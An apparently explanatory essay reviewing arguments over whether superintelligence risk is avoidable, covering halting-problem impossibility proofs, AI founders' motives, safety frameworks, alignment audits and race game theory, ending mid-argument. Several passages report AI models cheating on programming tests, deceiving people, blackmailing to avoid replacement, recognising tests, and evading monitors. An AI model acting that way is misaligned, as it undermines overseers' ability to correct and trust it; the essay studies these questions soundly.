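Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and co-author of the survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, makes the stronger claim that no future science will give people lasting control over a superintelligence. If he is right, the danger is unavoidable for anyone who builds one, however long they wait for better methods.

Yampolskiy argues that people can't work out exactly what a more intelligent system will do, because if they could, they would be as intelligent as it is. That is true, but control rarely requires exact predictions. The programmers of a strong chess program can't foresee its moves, yet they know that it will play legal ones and will probably win. Yampolskiy also describes a person who gives an AI the order "Disobey!" If the system obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done as it was told. The puzzle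 shows that no system can carry out every possible order, but it leaves open whether a system could carry out every order that makes sense.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues, offers a mathematical proof that builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. Turing showed that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

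If someone had a perfect halting checker, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the answer is that it will finish and finishes if the answer is that it will loop. The checker would be wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then imagine a perfect harm checker, which takes any program and its input and always correctly says whether running it would harm people. Their proof goes like this:

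1. Take any program P, and ask whether it ever finishes.
2. Write a new program that first runs P in isolation, where it can do no harm, and then, if P finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if P finishes, and otherwise it never does.
4. A perfect harm checker, applied to the new program, would therefore reveal whether P finishes.
5. P could be any program, so the harm checker would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve it, no perfect harm checker exists.

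The proof is sound, but it shows only that for every checker, there is some program that it gets wrong or never decides. It doesn't follow that there is some program that no one can check. A program that prints the word "hello" and stops, for example, is plainly harmless. A checker can also answer "don't know" instead of guessing. A developer who ran only the programs that such a checker approved would reject many harmless ones but never run a harmful one.

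Software engineers already work this way. In 2009 researchers in Australia announced a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, behaves as its specification requires. They could do this despite the halting problem because they wrote the program so that they could prove things about it. If the theorem ruled out safe superintelligence, it would also rule out safe autopilots, since no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it would crash an aircraft.

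In practice, nobody yet has a mathematical definition of harm, and nobody can prove much about how a large neural network will behave in the open world. The second difficulty lies in present methods, so it supports Yudkowsky's claim much better than Yampolskiy's. Yudkowsky doesn't hope for a proof of safety either, and in *Irretrievability* he says that mathematics can't provide one even in principle. The seL4 proof shows the kind of gap he has in mind, because it holds only if the hardware works as its designers assume. He thinks safety would have to come from understanding a system well enough to expect it to work, as engineers do with bridges.

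### Their explanation of the people who build

Anyone who argues that the danger is unavoidable has to explain why people started AI companies anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It* that the people who really understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies", and that those who did had found a way to convince themselves that everything would be fine.

In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect this. He says the most basic skill of an engineer in an unforgiving field is knowing which projects to refuse. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that stops people ageing, using the same careful process that gets probes to Mars, would refuse because nobody has a good enough theory of how such a virus would work. He argues that someone that wise wouldn't try to build superintelligence today, so the chief executives of AI companies "have been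 filtered" to be people who don't understand this. His argument combines the recognition claim and the restraint claim, because it treats wisdom as what makes people both see the danger and refrain from building superintelligence.

The authors consider a more cynical explanation, that engineers expect disaster whatever they do and may as well take the salary. They think this is partly true, particularly of Musk, but their main explanations are psychological. They also doubt the common reply that China will build superintelligence if American companies don't, since OpenAI's founders weren't saying this when they began.

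People get used to risk. In the 1950s anaesthetists lost between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate stayed about the same for more than two decades. It later fell about a hundredfold, after the profession adopted simple monitoring standards. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow an explanation from Hyman and Silver, who suggest that anaesthetists had come to see each death as a rare and unpreventable misfortune. AI researchers who casually share their estimates of the probability of catastrophe may have got used to danger in the same way.

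People also underestimate how hard their own projects will be, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses other engineers' specific warnings about the site, and puts the chance of trouble at 20% at most. They think AI executives' estimates are like the contractor's, and that the executives often have a favourite idea that seems to remove the difficulties.

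Finally, people can state a belief without feeling it. In 2015 Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The authors can't believe he was picturing his friends dead when he said it. They call the absence of grief or horror a "missing mood", a phrase from the economist Bryan Caplan. They also suspect that such talk was useful, because in 2015 it could bring an executive attention and tens of millions of dollars from funders who took the danger more seriously.

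These explanations are plausible, but the authors present them partly as guesses, and they explain less than they seem to. The anaesthetists' story is more encouraging than suits the authors' argument, since the profession did eventually fix the problem, although it had many separate deaths to learn from. The planning fallacy affects people who start restaurants as well as people who start AI companies, so it gives a reason to think that founders underrate the difficulty but doesn't show by how much. Calm is also poor evidence of disbelief, since surgeons stay calm about dangers they know are real. Yudkowsky himself observed in 2006 that people in general discuss human extinction with perfect calm, which suggests that such calm is common among people who have never founded anything.

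### What counts as understanding

The claim that people who understood the danger stayed out is easy to make true by definition. If starting an AI company is the only evidence that someone didn't understand the danger, no founder can be a counterexample. Testing the claim requires evidence of understanding that doesn't depend on what the person went on to do.

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, a frontier developer, even though he seems to have understood the danger, if understanding means knowing the arguments and taking them seriously. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, cites an article on DeepMind's origins which reports that Legg came across the idea of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. DeepMind was founded in 2010, after Yudkowsky had provided an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel. In an interview that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves quote,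 Legg put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

Ilya Sutskever, another example, helped found OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence Inc. The authors quote him saying that if people don't program the first general AIs correctly, natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first. Their own worry is similar, but he evidently thinks someone can program these AIs correctly.

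The authors could reply that Legg and Sutskever knew the arguments but didn't grasp their force. However, they also say that almost all the founders had seen the case for disaster, and that they know this because they "spoke to many of them beforehand". If so, informed people heard the case, in some instances from the people best able to make it, and went ahead. Understanding then has to mean more than having heard and discussed the arguments. If it means being convinced that disaster is nearly certain, the claim is probably true but unsurprising, since people wouldn't be expected to found a company they were sure would kill them. It also doesn't show that those who stayed out were right, because people who greatly overestimated the danger would have stayed out too.

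Some people don't fit the claim under either meaning. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "specieist" during a quarrel for preferring humans to the digital minds that might replace them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed everyone and took over. A person with these values might see the danger and not consider it a reason to stop.

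### The institute that meant to build it

Yudkowsky's own history is the most revealing test of whether those who saw the danger stayed out. Goertzel writes that in 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind, his AI company in New York, to persuade the staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Yudkowsky also showed him a programming language, Flare, that he was developing to create general AI. Goertzel later worked for a time as head of research at Yudkowsky's organisation. He accuses Yudkowsky of alternating for decades between saying that only he could build AI safely and saying that anyone who builds it will kill everyone.

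MIRI began as a project to build AI. It started in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and until 2006 it gave its purpose on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). The New Statesman (2025) gives the same account of its goal. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features a benevolent AI would need. The institute formally launched work on Flare in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

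Soares and Yudkowsky openly acknowledge this history in *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?* They write that the institute began "as a project to build superintelligence", that Yudkowsky took a year to realise this wouldn't automatically go well, and that he took a couple more years to see that making it go well would be "rather tricky". This fits poorly with Goertzel's memory of Yudkowsky already urging caution in 2000. One of them may have the dates slightly wrong, or Yudkowsky may have worried about other people's projects before he worried about his own.

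In those early years Yudkowsky also held something like the recognition claim. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected to a passage in the institute's 2001 design document that called government regulation unnecessary. The passage relied instead on the most advanced projects having something that would tend to make their AI friendly. Yudkowsky now believes almost the opposite about the leading companies.

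Accounts differ on how long the plan to build lasted. Dai, who had argued against it since 2004, says it still existed in about 2013. A commenter who has spent time with the institute's researchers for roughly a decade replied that in those years they mainly tried to solve alignment, build up a research field and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. MIRI (2025) describes its work from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research to make it possible to build such systems without catastrophe, which fits either account. Overall, the record looks more like a slow change of mind than the back-and-forth Goertzel describes.

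This history supports the careful form of the restraint claim. For several years, Yudkowsky saw that superintelligence could go badly and still meant to build it, which is roughly Amodei's position today. He gave up the plan because he came to believe that the problem was far beyond anyone's present ability and that the danger was unavoidable.

This case is stronger evidence against the recognition claim. Yudkowsky was clever and thought about little else, yet he needed a year to notice the danger and many more to conclude that he couldn't manage it. Someone with a faster route to superintelligence could have finished building it in that time. Dai thinks the world was lucky that the institute's ideas were so far from working. He argues that a small team working quickly and in secret could never have been sure enough of its design to switch it on, so the plan was pointless unless the team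 was reckless enough to do so anyway.

Soares and Yudkowsky cite the change of mind as a sign that they follow the evidence, and say they would love to change course again. They also ask readers to judge arguments rather than the people who make them, since a claim isn't false just because someone biased makes it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Yudkowsky's past refutes the case for unavoidable danger, because what he planned in 2001 has nothing to do with whether training can fix a system's goals. But the claim about who stayed out is about people, so his record is fair evidence against it. Judging arguments on their merits also means that Amodei's plans for building AI safely need an answer, whatever made him start a company.

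## The view that careful developers can manage the danger

The people who founded OpenAI and Anthropic mostly agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They went ahead because they believed some mixture of three things: that the danger depends on how people build the system, that developers can find and reduce it by testing systems as they become more capable, and that careful people should lead because someone will build advanced AI anyway.

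Only the claims about design and testing imply that the danger can be avoided. People who argue that careful developers should lead assume that advanced AI will be built anyway, and they could make that argument without any idea of how to build it safely.

### Why the founders entered the field

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman's argument there rests only on the inevitability of AI, but he discussed safety in later messages. In June he called it "a first-class requirement", and in a November email that OpenAI later published, he proposed bylaws requiring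 the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

In the announcement of OpenAI's launch (OpenAI 2015), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly", which implies that people could also build it correctly. They wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI added that policy and safety work alone wouldn't be enough, and that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

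Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need frontier models, which is a reason to build them whatever rivals do. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, which is useless if they argue badly. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly says that the company's best safety work has come from its most capable models. This is a good reason to give safety researchers access to frontier models, but a weaker one for founding another company to make them. Anthropic replies that ordinary customer access isn't enough, because researchers need to retrain models and examine their inner workings. A government could require companies to allow that, though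 none had when Anthropic began.

In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that the danger might be unavoidable. It said that existing safety methods might already be nearly sufficient, that success might take a large scientific effort, or that the problem might be essentially unsolvable. In that last case, the company wrote, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and its job would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm. Amodei's 2026 statement that he believes people can build AI safely is more confident than the company's 2023 position.

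It is hard to find out which possibility is real. Anthropic warned that an unsolvable problem might look like an easy one until very powerful systems exist, so developers should assume the problem may be unsolvable until they have enough evidence that it isn't. Yudkowsky could agree with nearly all of this, but he would object to building ever more powerful systems to find out.

### Testing each generation

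In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give the most detailed technical defence of testing. They plan for systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that the general ability of AI systems will grow without large jumps as developers gradually add computing power and research effort. Developers can then test each generation and correct mistakes before building the next. The assumption allows for very fast progress in calendar time, since AI systems may soon do much of the research. But the researchers concede that developers would very likely miss some major problem if they went in a single step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human labour.

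If AI ability grows smoothly, the system that matters most will be only slightly more capable than one that developers have already tested. This partly answers Yudkowsky's argument that humanity gets only one attempt. However, a system that behaves well only because it is weak could start to misbehave suddenly, even if its ability grows gradually.

Shah and his colleagues therefore want two lines of defence. Developers would first try to train the model to have the right goals, using AI systems to help people judge answers they couldn't judge alone. They would then limit what the model can reach and watch what it does, as they would with an employee who might steal. If training fails one time in ten and the controls miss one bad model in ten, both defences fail only one time in a hundred, provided the failures are independent. They probably aren't, because a model that can fool its trainers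 is also more likely to fool its monitors, but two defences should still be better than one.

The plan leaves "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work, and its authors call it a research agenda with many open problems. They give reasons to think that developers can manage systems around the level of the best humans, but they don't yet answer Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which is about systems far beyond that level.

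### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Companies' versions differ, but the basic design has four steps:

1. The developer sets a capability threshold, an ability that would let a model cause or enable severe harm.
2. It chooses a test and decides which score would suggest that a model is at or near the threshold.
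3. It specifies the safeguards that such a model needs, and prepares them before it expects to need them.
4. If a model reaches the threshold and the safeguards aren't ready, the developer halts its release, its further training or both.

Anthropic, for example, set its threshold for weapons of mass destruction at a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use the model, without its usual safeguards, scored 63%.

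Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards. Programs called classifiers checked conversations for dangerous requests and blocked the ones they found. Tighter security made it harder for anyone to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Under its policy, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back if these safeguards hadn't been ready. The original 2023 version also required it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, a promise it has since loosened.

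With a framework, developers choose the stopping point before they have a valuable product to lose, which improves on LeCun's expectation that they will simply stop when they see a danger. But the test measures the danger only indirectly. People may write a good plan but fail in a laboratory, or do badly in a two-day exercise but succeed given a year. Shah and his colleagues similarly note that real attackers may work much harder than the testers who try to break a model's safeguards, so they suggest giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

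A threshold is harder to write for a model with bad goals of its own. Shah and his colleagues could argue that the models of early 2025 were too weak to cause severe harm even if they tried, but they warned that this argument might soon stop applying. A developer would then have to show that its monitors would catch the model misbehaving, that training had given the model the intended goals, or that people understood its inner workings well enough to certify it as safe. Monitors that are themselves AI systems might help the model avoid detection, and nobody can train a model on every situation it will meet. Shah and his colleagues said they were far from being able to certify a model by understanding its inner workings.

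### Leike's case that alignment looks solvable

Jan Leike has spent years on a plan for the systems that Google DeepMind's researchers set aside. In 2023 he and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team aimed within four years to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research as well as people, and to use it to work out how to align superintelligence. Leike told 80,000 Hours that judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. For example, people can check a completed sudoku much faster than they can solve one. If alignment research is similar, people could supervise AI systems that do it faster than they can.

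He later moved to Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* he explains why he has become more optimistic than ever. Early in 2025 he was nervous about the models that developers had begun to train much more heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. These models cheated on programming tests and deceived people, and in trials most of them resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

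Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated audits. One AI system is given a scenario and tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and another grades the transcript. In one scenario, for example, the model can prevent its own shutdown only if people come to harm. On these audits Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Leike's main lesson is that simple interventions work well. His colleagues added some training examples and rewards aimed at the kind of misconduct seen in the blackmail trials, and the rate of that misconduct fell to roughly zero.

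A model might behave well in an audit only because it recognises the test. Leike says his colleagues found and removed training data that made Opus 4.5 more likely to do this, and that the model then recognised tests less often and behaved better. This is encouraging, but it is a developer's account of its own product, and he doesn't claim to know whether it holds for other companies' models. Audits also mainly find the kinds of misconduct their designers think to look for, and OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face the following summer.

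Leike himself says that developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, developers will be trying to improve a score on a test that they can't inspect and don't fully trust. Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic, similarly writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but that the hard part is still ahead.

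Leike would get around this by delegating. If developers can build a model that does alignment research as well as they do and that they trust more than themselves, they don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. They can check the model's work because alignment is their own field. He argues that if people can work out how to align superintelligence, an equally good AI researcher can too. Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code, and in an informal poll Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff rather than lose their AI tools.

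The AI systems Leike wants to use as researchers might do a century of work in a few years. Yudkowsky thinks that much work would be enough, but he also assumes unlimited retries, which these systems couldn't provide. They would also have to be trustworthy before the problem Leike wants them to work on had been solved, so his plan depends heavily on how well the audits measure a model's real goals.

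A reader commenting on Leike's post raised a further objection. Science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Leike suggests asking the models to replicate important results many times, which would catch accidents but not an error that every copy makes. People could not easily check for such errors either, because a research project involves small judgements throughout, from how to write the code to which results seem worth re-examining.

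### Building something else

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, advised OpenAI when it launched. He now thinks developers are building the wrong kind of system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues accept much of the case against present methods. They fear that ordinary training could give an AI agent a goal of preserving itself, and they think nobody should build superintelligent agents before finding a way to make them safe. But they believe a very capable system that doesn't pursue goals, which they call Scientist AI, could provide many of the benefits.

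In the Scientist AI design, one part generates theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. A language model first learns by imitating what people write, whereas Scientist AI would try to explain why they wrote it, so it could model a liar without learning to lie. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and design experiments, including in research on how to build smarter systems safely.

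Developers could also use Scientist AI to check the actions of ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a guardrail would block the action if that chance was above some limit. The limit would have to be extremely low, because an agent that took a million independent actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one. Estimates that small are very hard to test. The halting problem wouldn't rule out such a guardrail, though, because the guardrail would use probabilities rather than perfect verdicts.

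Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world, since an election forecast may change how people vote. To avoid this, Bengio and his colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imaginary world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. They also argue that more computing power would make their system safer by bringing it closer to the correct probabilities, which are the single best solution to its training. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, and any real system would fall short of it.

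The Scientist AI paper acknowledges that people could easily turn the system into an agent. Someone would only have to ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the action, report what happened and ask again. So the design protects against accidents much better than against misuse, and companies would still want to sell agents. Its greatest value might be political because, like the safer alternatives to mirror bacteria, a working Scientist AI could make it easier for governments to agree on limits for superintelligent agents. Nobody yet knows whether it would be as useful as the agents it is meant to replace.

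### Whether each careful entrant speeds up the race

The main objection to careful developers is that each new one gives the others a reason to hurry. The software researcher Andy Matuschak complained in his notes on *Core views* that Anthropic hadn't discussed either its effect on other companies or its own incentives, which he thought would push it strongly to speed up.

OpenAI's emails show how quickly this can happen. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff. The next day OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Within three months Musk wrote that they had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". Yet Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, took the danger at least as seriously as Musk and Altman did. Anyone who trusts themselves more than their rivals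 can use the argument for careful leadership, so all of them may conclude that they should enter the race.

Anthropic replies that it recognises the trade-off and tries to limit the damage. In *Core views* it said that it didn't generally publish research on making models more capable. It also said it had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only once the gap with publicly available models had narrowed. A company that releases what others already offer probably doesn't speed up its competitors much, but this defence doesn't apply to a company whose models are ahead.

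OpenAI offered a more ambitious answer in its Charter. If a safety-minded project came close to building general AI first, typically meaning a better-than-even chance of success within two years, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. This would end a race between two careful developers, but only if OpenAI judged the other one to be careful, and its early view of DeepMind suggests how hard that would be. Altman (2026) doesn't repeat the promise in *Our principles*. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Euronews (2026) noted that *Our principles* puts more weight than the Charter on society adapting to each level of AI.

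Other defenders of careful development want rules that would bind everyone. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei has called for laws requiring every frontier company to be open about its safety practices. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he also describes political institutions as slow, comparing them to Treebeard from *The Lord of the Rings*. Shah and his colleagues accept that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a careless one races ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he believes the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7%, given international coordination and large investment in safety. His estimate supports the view that the danger is manageable, but much of the work would be beyond any single company.

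The founders' last defence is that the race would have happened without them. Even if that is true, a founder who is right about being more careful than the others could still make things worse by entering. In the earlier example, staying out left a 27% risk of disaster, and the careful developer's own system carried a 10% risk. Suppose that entering gives the careful developer a 40% chance of building first. Otherwise its rivals build first, and because they are in more of a hurry, their system carries a 35% risk. The total risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 35%, or 25%, so entering helps slightly. If the careful developer's chance of building first is only 30%, the total is 27.5%, and staying out would have been safer. These numbers are invented, but nobody has reliable ones.

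## The view that knowing the danger does not stop people from building

Defenders of careful development believe that their involvement lowers the risk. Katja Grace's argument applies even to people who don't believe this. In a 2022 article for AI Impacts, she argued that people with ordinary values, who would strongly prefer humanity to survive, may still have reason to deploy an AI system that they know could end it. If she is right, people who see the danger may build advanced AI anyway, without being foolish, ignorant or unusually wicked.

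### Why ordinary values may not be enough

Grace gives the example of a client who can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes that the AI has bad motives and that relying on such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, which the client cares about. But one purchase adds very little to that problem, and the client isn't willing to pay an extra $9,900 to avoid so small a harm.

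In an example closer to a frontier developer's situation, someone has to choose between deploying the largest model yet and trying to call off the project. They believe that models will threaten humanity's existence at some size, but they don't know which, and they put the chance that this model is large enough at 1%. If they value humanity's future ten times as much as their career, a 1% chance of losing that future matters to them as much as losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would probably hurt their career more than that, so they deploy. If seventy people in turn each took an independent 1% risk, the chance of disaster would be about 50%.

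Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. For most of the scenarios he considers, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI would be justified, even if people placed no value on future generations. So an entirely selfish public should want a lot of caution. But a developer with several million dollars at stake in a project would still gain by taking the 1% risk, while the cost to some 340 million Americans would be about $34 trillion.

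The gap is wider for an employee. If one engineer's work raises the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, the added risk to the engineer's own life is equivalent to losing about $100 on the same valuation. The salary may be six or seven figures, according to If Anyone Builds It. The engineer also has little to gain from finding out whether the danger is real. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument about voters, who lose little by holding mistaken beliefs because one vote almost never decides an election. Grace's reasoning therefore weakens the recognition claim as well as the restraint claim.

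Her argument is less convincing in two respects. First, she expected that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that caused it, which makes it easier to ignore. Someone who shares Hubinger's fear that everyone could die within ten years can't treat it as a problem for strangers in the future. Second, a chief executive who shut down a leading project might change a good deal, even if one engineer's refusal may change very little.

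### A small model of the decision

How much the private prize matters, and how much the behaviour of others matters, is easier to see with some algebra. Let V be what the future is worth to a developer that stays out, provided there is no catastrophe, and W what it is worth if the developer builds and all goes well. In a catastrophe the developer gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if it builds, and *r* the chance if it stays out. Building is the better choice for the developer when

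(1 − *p*) × W > (1 − *r*) × V.

Suppose that success would make the developer's future 20% better, so W is 1.2 × V. If nobody else would build, *r* is zero and the developer accepts any risk below 1 − 1/1.2, or 16.7%. That is a large risk to impose on everyone for a modest private gain. Still, a sole developer would not build if it thought disaster nearly certain.

If other developers would create a 20% risk anyway, the limit rises to 1 − 0.8/1.2, or 33.3%. If the developer's choice does not change the risk, so that *p* equals *r*, the developer builds at any risk below 100%. Even at 99%, building is worth 0.012 × V and staying out is worth 0.01 × V.

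Suppose a developer values everyone else's survival at a hundred times its own ordinary future. With V at 101 and W at 101.2, it would accept a risk of only about 0.2% if it were alone. If others would create a 20% risk anyway, it would build at any risk up to about 20.2%. Its concern for others stops it from adding much danger, but doesn't keep it out of a race it thinks it can't affect. So selfishness matters much less to Grace's conclusion than the belief that others will build.

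### When fear can hold rivals back

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reports that many students ask why people are still building superintelligence once they fully grasp the argument that it could kill everyone. The usual answer is that AI is an arms race, and if one side stops, the other will carry on. But whether the other side carries on may depend on what it expects the first to do.

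Consider two developers, each with a future worth 100 if neither builds. The winner of a race gets 120 and the loser gets 80. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The chance of catastrophe is the same whether one builds or both do. One developer's expected results are then:

| Risk of catastrophe | Neither builds | It builds alone | Its rival builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
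| 10% | 100 | 108 | 72 | 90 |
| 30% | 100 | 84 | 56 | 70 |

At a 10% risk, each developer does better by building whether or not the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 30%, a developer does better by building only if its rival builds. Two developers that trust each other to stay out therefore have no reason to build, but without that trust they will race. This is a trust dilemma. With these numbers, it replaces the prisoner's dilemma once the risk passes 16.7%, the same limit as for a sole developer.

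Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The usual argument for the United States to race assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman reply that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, because it could lead to war or to a system nobody controls, so cooperation is the better strategy. By Tan's account, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Root (2026) similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding existential risk to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

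These results partly support the claim that people who see the danger refrain from building, since a danger that both sides recognise can keep both from building. But each side also has to believe that the other recognises it. A developer that puts the risk at 30% will still build if it thinks its rival puts the risk at 5%, because it will expect the rival to build.

The belief that a rival is racing may also be wrong. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, American developers who build because they think China will build anyway are overestimating *r*, and their building may help provoke China into racing.

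### How competition wears down precautions

Developers that have decided to build AI still choose how carefully to do it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gain speed by giving up safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%. Teams may also mind a rival's success, and at the highest level of enmity they consider it as bad as a disaster.

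A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The teams stop cutting when these effects balance. If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, the balance comes at a safety level of

μ / (*e* × *n*),

where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, and μ is the highest capability a team could have. If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With μ at 1 and enmity at its highest, two teams choose a safety level of a half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

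In this model, if each of two bitter rivals learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. This suggests that developers might act less safely if they learn they are behind. But the model assumes that full precautions always remove the danger and that no team can leave the race. It therefore shows how people who could build safely might fail to do so, but not whether anyone would refrain from building something that no precaution could make safe.

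Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, instead assumes that every developer ends up with a system it can use. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its system. Looser restrictions make a system more competitive, but beyond some unknown point the system destroys everyone, so the risk to everyone depends on the least restricted system. Once one developer has loosened its restrictions, the others add no danger by matching it, and they become less competitive if they don't. They all end up with equally loose restrictions, and how low the risk can be depends only on the developer that most wants to win.

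Polborn quotes Arthur Compton's first reaction to the possibility of an atomic bomb igniting the ocean. Compton wrote that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. In Polborn's model, a developer with Compton's scruples would not make its rivals more careful.

Even a small prize can lead to a large risk. Suppose the rival keenest to win values victory a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. Under Polborn's formula, the safest outcome that two rivals can sustain carries a 6.7% chance of catastrophe when the stronger system has a moderate advantage. That chance rises to about 42% if the contest is ten times as sensitive to differences in strength. The rivals can also always end up in a worse outcome where nobody imposes any restrictions, because no one gains by being the only careful one.

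With five rivals instead of two, the 6.7% falls to about 4.5%. This contradicts Armstrong and his colleagues' result for teams that don't know their capabilities. In their race, only the winner's precautions matter, so a team with more rivals is less likely to win and therefore less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. In Polborn's contest, the least restricted developer's carelessness endangers it however many rivals it has, and a small advantage is less likely to bring victory when there are more of them.

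Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), suggests the opposite. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving general AI has a negative expected value for them. None of these models is enough on its own to justify recommending that developers be merged or broken up.

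### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of catastrophe need not deter people from building advanced AI, however large the catastrophe, because the loser of the race suffers it too.

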